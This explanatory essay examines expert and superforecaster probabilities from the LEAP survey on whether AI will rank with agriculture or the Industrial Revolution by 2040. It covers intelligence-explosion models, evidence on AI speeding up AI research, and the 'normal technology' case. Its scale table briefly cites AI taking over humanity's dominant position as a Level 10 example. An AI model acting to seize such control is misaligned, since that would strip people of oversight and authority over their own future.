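# Will AI rank among the most consequential technologies in history? Expert probabilities for 2040 and how far to trust them

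## The question put to the experts, and their answers

In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) gave, on average, a 35% chance that by the end of 2040 AI will have changed human society at least as much as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution did. They gave another 35% to the next level down, which includes electricity and the automobile, and the remaining 30% to lower levels, which range from social media down to a leading brand of windshield wiper. The figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are. Since June 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of AI experts, forecasters with strong records, and the American public. It asked the panel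 to compare AI with past technologies in the first round, called Wave 1, and again in Wave 8.

People have long compared AI with the internet, electricity or fire, usually without saying how sure they were or what would count as being wrong. Each LEAP panelist has to say how sure they are by spreading 100% of probability over a fixed list of ranks, and many have now done this twice, about nine months apart. Nobody will ever score the answers, so what would count as being wrong is still unsettled.

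### Silver's scale

The ranks come from the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver, an American statistician best known for forecasting elections, proposed in his book *On the Edge* (2024). The blogger thezvi quotes the definition at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Each step on the scale multiplies by ten, an idea Silver took from the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised in 1935. Silver writes that a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times as powerful as a magnitude 6, though more precisely the shaking is ten times as large and the energy about thirty-two times. A Level 9 technology therefore has about ten times the effect of a Level 8 and a hundred times the effect of a Level 7. So an expert who answers "electricity" and an expert who answers "agriculture" differ by a factor of ten, at least nominally.

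The other idea is that technologies get rarer at higher levels. Magnitude 6 earthquakes strike about ten times as often as magnitude 7s, and Silver expects something similar of technologies. So he describes a Level 6 as making the shortlist for technology of the year, a Level 7 as among the leading inventions of its decade, and a Level 8 as a candidate for technology of the century. He thinks there are at most about ten Level 9s.

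The LEAP question starts at Level 5, so Levels 1 to 4 hardly matter here. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, Level 2 is a cooking trick known only to one family, Level 3 is an idea that gets as far as a patent, and Level 4 is a product that somebody pays for.

| Level | Label in the LEAP question | Examples given to the panel | Other examples from Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers | Cool Ranch Doritos |
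| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder (VCR) | Post-it notes, the microwave oven |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Blockchain, the record-keeping method behind Bitcoin |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | The internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | Fire, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
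| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Silver puts nuclear weapons at Level 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, though he admits they are an odd case, since people who live under a superpower's protection may barely notice them. His Level 10 example is AI taking control of the planet from humans. A high level therefore means a large effect, good or bad, so an expert who fears catastrophe could give Level 10 the same probability as one who expects an age of plenty.

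The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately whether AI's effects would be good or bad. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) and 42.0% of the public.

Where an invention belongs on the scale is debatable. The blogger thezvi objects to Silver's placing of blockchain among the 7s, above the microwave oven, and ran a series of reader polls to test the rankings. Blockchain lost heavily to the Level 6 inventions, microwave ovens lost to the more convincing 7s, and electricity easily beat the internet and the automobile, which Silver ranks as its equals. These were informal polls of one writer's followers, but the pattern is believable. People can often say which of two inventions mattered more,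 but a scale with tenfold steps requires them to judge how many times more, which is much harder.

### The wording of the question

The question, printed in full in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), asks for the probability that AI, at the end of 2040, will have reached each level of "net impact on human society" compared with past technological events. Each panelist assigns a probability to each of Levels 5 to 10, and the six must add up to 100%. The Institute averages the answers for each level to get a group result. On most LEAP questions it reports the median (the middle answer) instead, but the six medians might not add up to 100% as the averages do.

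"Net" can be read in more than one way, and so can some of the examples. "Impact" is clearer. The panelists had to judge how AI will have affected society by 2040, rather than what AI systems will be able to do.

In another Wave 1 question, the Institute described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and told panelists to consider what AI can do and ignore adoption. In the rapid version, AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them: autonomous researchers finish years of work in weeks or months, and no freelance programmer can keep up. Experts gave that version a 23% chance on average, superforecasters 14% and the public 26%.

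The public expected slightly more than the experts from AI's abilities in 2030, but gave AI a much smaller chance of reaching the top levels of Silver's Richter scale, which concerns its effect on society, in 2040. The two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the dates differ and the 2030 question asks what share of panelists will pick each version when the time comes. Still, it would be a mistake to read a forecast on Silver's scale as a forecast of how capable AI will be.

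### Who was on the panel

Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Institute sought people whom a policymaker might plausibly consult, and recruited from lists of the most-cited AI researchers, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND.

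The panel also has 60 superforecasters. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were mainly about geopolitics over fairly short periods, so the superforecasters' skill is well attested, but on a different kind of question. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public, many of them unusually diligent participants in the Institute's earlier studies. The Institute weights their answers to match the US population.

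Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the recruitment lists took part. Participants also differed from the wider group in ways that could affect the results. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about catastrophic risks from AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. To correct for both differences, the Institute gave over-represented groups less weight and under-represented groups more. It also weighted the four fields equally. These adjustments hardly changed the headline results.

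That is reassuring up to a point, but weighting can correct an imbalance only in things the Institute measured, such as age or employer. Interest in AI is an obvious candidate for an unmeasured imbalance. Someone who thinks AI is a passing fad has less reason to answer monthly surveys about it, though the $2,000 annual fee may keep a few uninterested people taking part.

Across the first three waves, differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people were small and rarely statistically significant. This counts against the suspicion that high probabilities come mainly from people with a product to sell. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Each survey had five or six questions, so a typical expert spent perhaps eight minutes on the one about 2040.

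### The answers in 2025 and 2026

In Wave 1, over the summer of 2025, experts gave on average a 63% chance that AI would reach Level 8 or above by 2040 and a 32% chance that it would reach Level 9 or above. They gave a 16% chance to Level 6 or below, which would put AI no higher than the video recorder, leaving about 21% for Level 7, the rank of social media. The public gave 43% to Level 8 or above and 22% to Level 9 or above, and leaned towards Level 7. Superforecasters gave estimates between those of the two groups.

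In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters' figures were very close, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports only a mean level for the public in its summary of the wave.

| Group and wave | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 8 or above | Level 9 or above | Mean level, people who answered both waves |
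|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Wave 1 | 31% | – | – | 63% | 32% | 7.86 |
| Experts, Wave 8 | 35% | 24% | 11% | 70% | 35% | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters, Wave 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 7.50 |
| Superforecasters, Wave 8 | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 65.5% | 31.5% | 7.89 |
| Public, Wave 1 | 21% | – | – | 43% | 22% | 7.18 |
| Public, Wave 8 | – | – | – | – | – | 7.25 |

A person's mean level is the average of the level numbers, weighted by the probability they gave each level. Someone with 50% on Level 7 and 50% on Level 9 has a mean of 8. The group's mean is the average of these individual means. It is hard to interpret on a scale with tenfold steps, but it is useful for tracking change.

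The probability experts gave to Level 9 or above may have risen from 32% to 35% because experts changed their minds, or just because different people answered the survey. The last column avoids that problem. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, closing more than half the gap between them. The public's mean moved by only 0.07.

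Individual forecasts changed far more than the averages did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level between the waves, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level. Taken literally, this means about a quarter of them changed their estimate of AI's importance by a factor of more than ten in nine months. News about AI must explain some of this, but the panelists all lived through the same news and moved in opposite directions. It is likely that many had no very firm view to begin with, or read the levels differently the second time.

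The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was Level 7 in Wave 1 (38%) and Level 8 by Wave 8 (43%). So although the experts as a group give AI a one-in-three chance of matching agriculture, just over half of them think it is more likely to match electricity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next two surveys dealt with other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and the spread of authoritarian government. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which closed on July 7, 2026, and dealt with health, economic growth and life satisfaction. Neither summary has new answers on Silver's scale, so the spring figures were still the latest as of Wave 10. They predate all AI developments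 since mid-May.

Earlier surveys of AI experts offer little to compare with these figures. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of them drew on people who publish at the big machine-learning conferences, and several asked about particular milestones in AI capabilities.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published a survey on AI's impact over the next twenty years. But Pew asked for opinions, not forecasts, as Murphy and colleagues point out, so the survey has no probability to compare with LEAP's 35%.

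### Why nobody can score the answers

Most LEAP questions resolve, meaning that a rule fixed in advance determines the answer so that the Institute can score the forecasts. In Wave 1, panelists also forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That question will resolve to the score reported for the chosen date by Epoch AI, the organization behind the test. Murphy and colleagues write that the Richter-scale question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective."

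The Institute awards prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve, using scoring rules that reward people for stating the probabilities they believe. For this question, it instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons, so a panelist could win with a good argument for a number that turns out to be badly wrong.

The Institute could have planned to score this question by a vote in 2040, even though it is subjective. The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress is also subjective, and the Institute plans to settle it with a panel vote in December 2030. But a 2040 vote would record only what experts then believe about AI's importance, and it would come too late for anyone who wants to know now whether to trust the 35%.

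Ideally, we would check the experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 30% chance. If 6 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 30%. If 12 happen, the forecasts were too low, and if only 1 happens, they were probably too high. The check needs a good number of events. You can learn very little from one event, because a 35% forecast is compatible with either outcome. So even if someone found a fair way to resolve the LEAP question in 2040, the answer alone would not show whether the experts had been well calibrated.

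Researchers can check calibration on a large scale when questions resolve. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Forecasts made hours to years ahead generally matched how often the events happened, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Groups of forecasters can evidently be well calibrated, but this finding comes from events that a rule could settle, which are very different from a judgment about whether AI in 2040 resembles the wheel.

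Another possible check is a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A forecaster can use it as a starting probability. Silver's labels imply rough base rates, since there should be about one technology of the century per century and about one technology of the millennium per millennium.

Murphy and colleagues hope to assess the long-range forecasts indirectly, by finding which panelists do well on questions that resolve soon and then looking at what those people expect later on. In an early attempt with members of the public, whose accuracy the Institute knew from other studies, past accuracy did not separate the optimists about AI from the skeptics. Its correlations with forecasts about AI were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, and their direction varied by question. The more accurate people expected less from AI in drug discovery and self-driving cars, but more investment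 in AI and more use of AI companions. The pattern may be clearer among the experts as their own forecasts resolve. Even then, someone would have to show that people who are good at predicting next year's test scores are also good at predicting what society will be like in 2040.

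## The case that AI will rank with agriculture or the Industrial Revolution

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects, so people can use it to discuss very powerful AI without first agreeing on how it would work. Either a machine with human-like general intelligence or a collection of narrower systems would count if it changed society enough.

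Karnofsky's threshold is close to Level 9 on Silver's scale, but it only requires AI to set off the transition, while the LEAP question concerns the impact AI has had by the end of 2040. If an AI system started a second industrial revolution in 2039, it would meet Karnofsky's threshold, but a careful panelist might still rate AI's impact by the end of 2040 at Level 7 or 8. After Karnofsky set this threshold, Open Philanthropy helped fund LEAP, as Murphy and colleagues disclose.

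Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company Google DeepMind, went further. He told the *Guardian* in 2025 that AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Taken literally, ten times bigger is a full step up Silver's scale, to Level 10. Ten times faster would fit roughly a century of change into a decade, which would just about finish before 2040. Hassabis has spent his career building AI and has an interest in its importance, so his comparison should be judged on the argument behind it.

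### Automating invention

The main argument for Levels 9 and 10 is that AI could think of new inventions as well as make them possible. Electricity made thousands of later inventions possible, but people still had to think of them. Karnofsky made a version of this argument in a 2021 series of essays that imagined AI automating all the human work needed to advance science and technology. Such AI would produce new medicines, materials and machines, some of which might rank at Level 7 or 8 themselves. Ten inventions as important as electricity would, at least nominally, add up to a Level 9.

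This assumes that AI gets credit for what it invents. The LEAP question doesn't specify whether it should, but giving AI that credit seems fair, since agriculture owes its rank largely to the cities and states it made possible.

The panelists differ enormously on how much AI will invent. Murphy and colleagues report that the top quarter of experts expect most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs that AI discovered, while the bottom quarter expect less than 10%. The forecasters' written reasons are also divided. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a summary of the survey's fourth wave in late 2025, some argue that better AI agents will let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more people. Others attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centers to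 a bubble.

An expert can give Level 9 a good chance without expecting superhuman AI in the next few years. Leaders of the big AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel rejected such dates. In 2025, the experts gave a 32% chance to Level 9 or above and a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, so at least 9 of the 32 percentage points must come from futures without rapid progress by 2030.

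Zvi Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI reaching Level 9 and staying there for long. When GPT-4 was still the standard of comparison, he thought AI was already certain to reach 8.0 eventually, even without major improvements, and about 8.5 with the improvements he was confident of. He thought any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models would take AI into the 9s. AI that good would probably be smarter than people, or able to help build something that was, and he considers creating such machines a bigger event than agriculture or fire.

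The panel's numbers don't fit this view very well. If Level 9 quickly led to Level 10, the experts would have had little reason in spring 2026 to put twice as much probability on Level 9 as on Level 10, unless they expected AI to be passing through Level 9 just as 2040 ended. Presumably many experts can imagine AI that does most office work and much laboratory work under human direction, changing society as much as the steam engine and the factory did, without ever taking over. Mowshowitz also gives no dates. His argument bears on 2040 only if AI keeps improving quickly after it becomes useful for research.

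### The feedback model

One reason to expect this is that AI could do the research that improves AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion." *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems.

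Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on two quantities. Ord starts from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research work they can do with a given amount of computing power. Then

rate of change of A = δ × (research effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to more research effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice it is probably lower, since researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out. They can remove duplicated text from training data only once, for example.

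With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, because ideas get harder to find and nobody is added to look for them. Now suppose AI does all the research. Effort then equals computing power multiplied by A, because a doubling of efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research. Substitute this into the equation, hold computing power constant, and divide both sides by A:

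growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the extra research effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If β is larger, growth slows down, even with AI doing all the work.

If λ−β = 0.2, A's growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, each time A doubles, so each doubling takes 1/1.15, or 87%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 0.87 years, the one after that 0.76, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years using the unrounded figures, so mathematically A would become infinite at that point. With λ−β = −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

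| λ−β | Each doubling compared with the one before | First ten doublings, if the first takes a year | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% as long | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years | No end |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20.2 years | No end |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. They take less than six years in the top row and more than twenty in the bottom row, although both start at the same speed. If the first doubling began in 2030, only the faster case would reach a thousandfold gain by 2040, and it would do so before 2036.

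Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. He points out that progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example, the nineteenth doubling would take about a month, and later ones would take days and then minutes. Training and testing a large model takes time, so the doublings could not keep getting shorter in this way. Ord also shows that slightly different equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

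The point about infinity matters less for the LEAP question than it may seem to. After a little over seven years in the example, a doubling takes a month and AI is already about 260,000 times as efficient as at the start. Research on that scale might well be enough for a Level 9 even if progress then stopped.

A more serious problem is that A measures the amount of AI work but not its quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion." Tadepalli makes the same complaint, pointing out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If they couldn't, then a million cheap copies of a mediocre AI researcher may not be worth much either. But AI systems can work on making their successors smarter as well as cheaper, so Ord considers the model something of a lower bound.

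### What the estimates say about the loop

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, distinguishes between capability and efficiency in his model. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly but then has to wait for humans to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

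Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency and capability each double when the total research done so far doubles. Growth speeds up indefinitely if both numbers are above 1. For efficiency, the number corresponds to λ/β, so it is above 1 when λ−β is above zero. Economists prefer the ratio because A has no natural units. To measure capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. This length has doubled every four to seven months.

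Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random for the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

An efficiency estimate of 1.07 is only just high enough for explosive growth. Even if λ is 1, the highest value the model allows, λ−β is only about 0.065, and each doubling takes about 96% as long as the last. Growth accelerates much more slowly than in the example with 0.2. With λ still at 1, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the one before at the bottom of the interval, and about two-thirds as long at the top.

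The uncertainty comes largely from one input, how quickly AI systems have been getting more efficient at fixed tasks. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli's draws are ranked by efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, but 85% of the fastest fifth did. So the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about this rate, and a few good measurements could raise or lower it substantially.

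An explosion could also be too small to matter much by 2040. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would put AI about two years ahead of schedule. That could be dangerous for a society trying to keep up, but it would change a forecast about 2040 only as much as moving the date to 2042. Ten years of progress in one would matter much more, but Forethought considers that unlikely, even though it is a research group that takes the idea of an explosion very seriously.

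### Computing power and experiments

All these calculations treat research mainly as thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power AI researchers need to think, and he does not consider whether a shortage of it for training or experiments could prevent an explosion.

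As a rough calculation, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give the explosive exponent of 0.2 from before. If thinking accounts for half of the return to research effort and experiments for the other half, and fixed computing power holds the number of experiments constant, then only the thinking half grows as A rises. The exponent becomes 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The explosion would continue only if thinking accounted for more than two-thirds of the return. By the same arithmetic, an efficiency estimate of 1.07 would require thinking to account for more than 93%.

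People who expect an explosion reasonably reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers can run more of them each year. If the computing needed for each experiment falls as fast as the computing needed for thinking, the exponent goes back to 0.2. But researchers may need bigger experiments over time, since a trick that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger at the leading companies, and the case for a software explosion depends heavily on the answer.

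In practice, computing power isn't fixed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects the capacity of the world's largest data centers to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This growth helps the case for Level 9 because it allows fast progress even if software alone can't sustain it, but it also makes progress depend on money. In The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, describes the industry's spending on data centers as a bet on AI that improves itself. He admits that today's revenue cannot justify the spending and warns of a possible "air pocket." If AI's ability to improve itself turns out to be weak, investors may also stop paying for the computers that could have made up for it.

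### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies now use AI for a large part of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code as of May 2026. Anthropic compares the remaining progress toward AI that could design its own successor to advancing through a career. A junior employee fixes a specified fault, a more experienced one works out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. The AI would have to do all three.

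Experts read the same trend differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop the Georgetown University research center held in July 2025, describes some observers who see the beginnings of fully automated AI research and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Industry leaders tend towards the first view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a statement signed by employees of the main Western AI companies, including several chief scientists and chief executives. They write that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research," but acknowledge that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

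The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind, and it seems to point both ways. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," although AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. On November 29, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

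Figures from the safety report, also given by The News International, help explain the difference. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. Between April and September 2026, the share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from about 44% to 91%. Yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If AI had made the whole research process twice as fast, doubling its share of the coding should have had some effect on the speed of progress. The company found no significant effect, so writing code was probably not what slowed the researchers down.

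Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more research effort every year to keep up a steady pace. AI may now be supplying much of the extra effort. In that case, AI is a major factor in the company's progress, even though that progress isn't accelerating. The model gives this result when λ−β is close to zero.

Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to how quickly Google releases models. It released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and he credited AI with the faster schedule. But faster engineering can produce several versions of a model in quick succession without making the best model improve any faster. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the loop of AI helping to build AI runs on its own.

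Neither source is disinterested. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which gives its executives a reason to talk up self-improvement. A safety report creates an incentive to play it down, since evidence of acceleration would raise awkward questions about risk. The report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the interview rests on one executive's impression. As of autumn 2026, then, AI was doing much of the work of AI research without clearly speeding up the research as a whole. This supports Levels 9 and 10 less strongly than the coding figures alone would. It doesn't rule out a later acceleration, because in Tadepalli's model the tasks that still require humans limit the overall pace until AI can do enough of them.

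### The evidence from mathematics

There is now little doubt that AI can do mathematical research of the highest order. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the LEAP panel's forecast for AI solving one of them ran to 2040. These results refute the old objection that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They also make it much more plausible that AI could come up with the ideas needed to advance AI research.

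Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though. An AI system can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a computer can easily check a fully formal one. AI research, by contrast, needs training runs, and drug research needs patients and years of trials. In the feedback model's terms, mathematics is nearly all thinking, so success there is weak evidence about how much experiments will slow progress in other fields.

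The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even weaker evidence of impact. For a century or more, mathematicians had been proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true, so the proof mainly confirmed existing work. It is a magnificent achievement, but it has not changed most people's lives since October. Reaching Level 9 by 2040 would require discoveries of that quality in fields such as medicine and energy, early enough for factories, hospitals and governments to be using them by then.

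## The case that AI will rank with electricity or the internet, or lower

The main reason to think AI will rank at Level 8 or lower in 2040 is that inventions change society only when people use them, and adoption can take much longer than invention. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which predicts that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. Narayanan also co-authored the LEAP paper.

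Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal." Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are arguing for Level 8 on Silver's scale, and they object to being called skeptics. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species that will soon outgrow human control and remake the world by itself.

### Why a useful technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps, each with its own speed limits. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organizations decide to use the products and change how they work.

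Legal work shows how these limits add up. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. A company has to turn a model into a product reliable enough for legal work. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, firms have to reorganize around it, and courts may have to change their rules. The last steps are usually the slowest. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, quotes the essay's central claim that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change."

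Better AI doesn't necessarily remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm this does. Much better technology has existed for decades, so more intelligence probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

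Radiology is a similar case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides instead show forecasts of radiology employment growing for decades. There may be more to the job than a list of tasks, and he doesn't think the forecast growth is due to any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

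ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and many people say AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these users were mostly curious people trying it out, and that a year later the number had apparently grown only to 200 million. They care more about how much people use AI, and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day.

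That example also counts against them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the right model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A single product update changed people's habits without years of adjustment. Better products will probably remove some other barriers to adoption too, but they are less likely to change laws, professional licensing and the structure of companies.

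In November 2026 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). If he is right, this is some evidence for Level 8 but little against Level 9, because early adoption might look ordinary in both cases.

### Level 8 in 2040, and perhaps Level 9 later

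A technology that is adopted slowly can still have a large effect in the end. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a major AI conference in July that AI is "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution." That is Level 9 in the LEAP question, so Narayanan could agree with the people who expect AI to reach Level 9 and disagree only about when. If the transformation takes several decades, most of it will still be ahead in 2040, and Level 8 would be a reasonable answer for that year.

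Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as the median outcome and deliberately give no probabilities. This makes it easier to reconcile with the LEAP forecasts, since the middle of the experts' distribution in spring 2026 was also at Level 8. Someone could accept everything in *AI as Normal Technology* as the most likely course of events and still give Level 9 or above a 35% chance. To show that 35% is too high, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to argue that faster change is improbable, not just less likely than slow change.

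They still argue this, though less firmly than they used to. In 2025 they wrote that AI improving itself would not lead to superintelligence, because the external bottlenecks would remain, but they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In 2026 Narayanan put the exception up front, saying the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeated that human and organizational change would set the pace more than progress in AI's capabilities. It also announced a new research organization that will study these bottlenecks and the prospects for self-improvement.

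A slow start would lower AI's rank in 2040, the date in the LEAP question, whether or not AI is fundamentally like past technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because a technology that could eventually do all human work would be unlike electricity even if it spread at the same speed.

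Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. He evidently did not think this had happened by July 2026, when he called the framework correct. AI agents have improved quickly, so people could reasonably disagree about how close they are to being such an assistant.

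### How bottlenecks limit output

A LEAP panelist who expected a smaller impact from AI compared the economy to world shipping. If shipping grew enormously, a bottleneck in the Suez or Panama Canal would become far more costly. Similarly, the faster AI makes some work, the more the remaining slow work matters. The panelist guessed that the economy contains thousands or even millions of such bottlenecks, most of which nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up.

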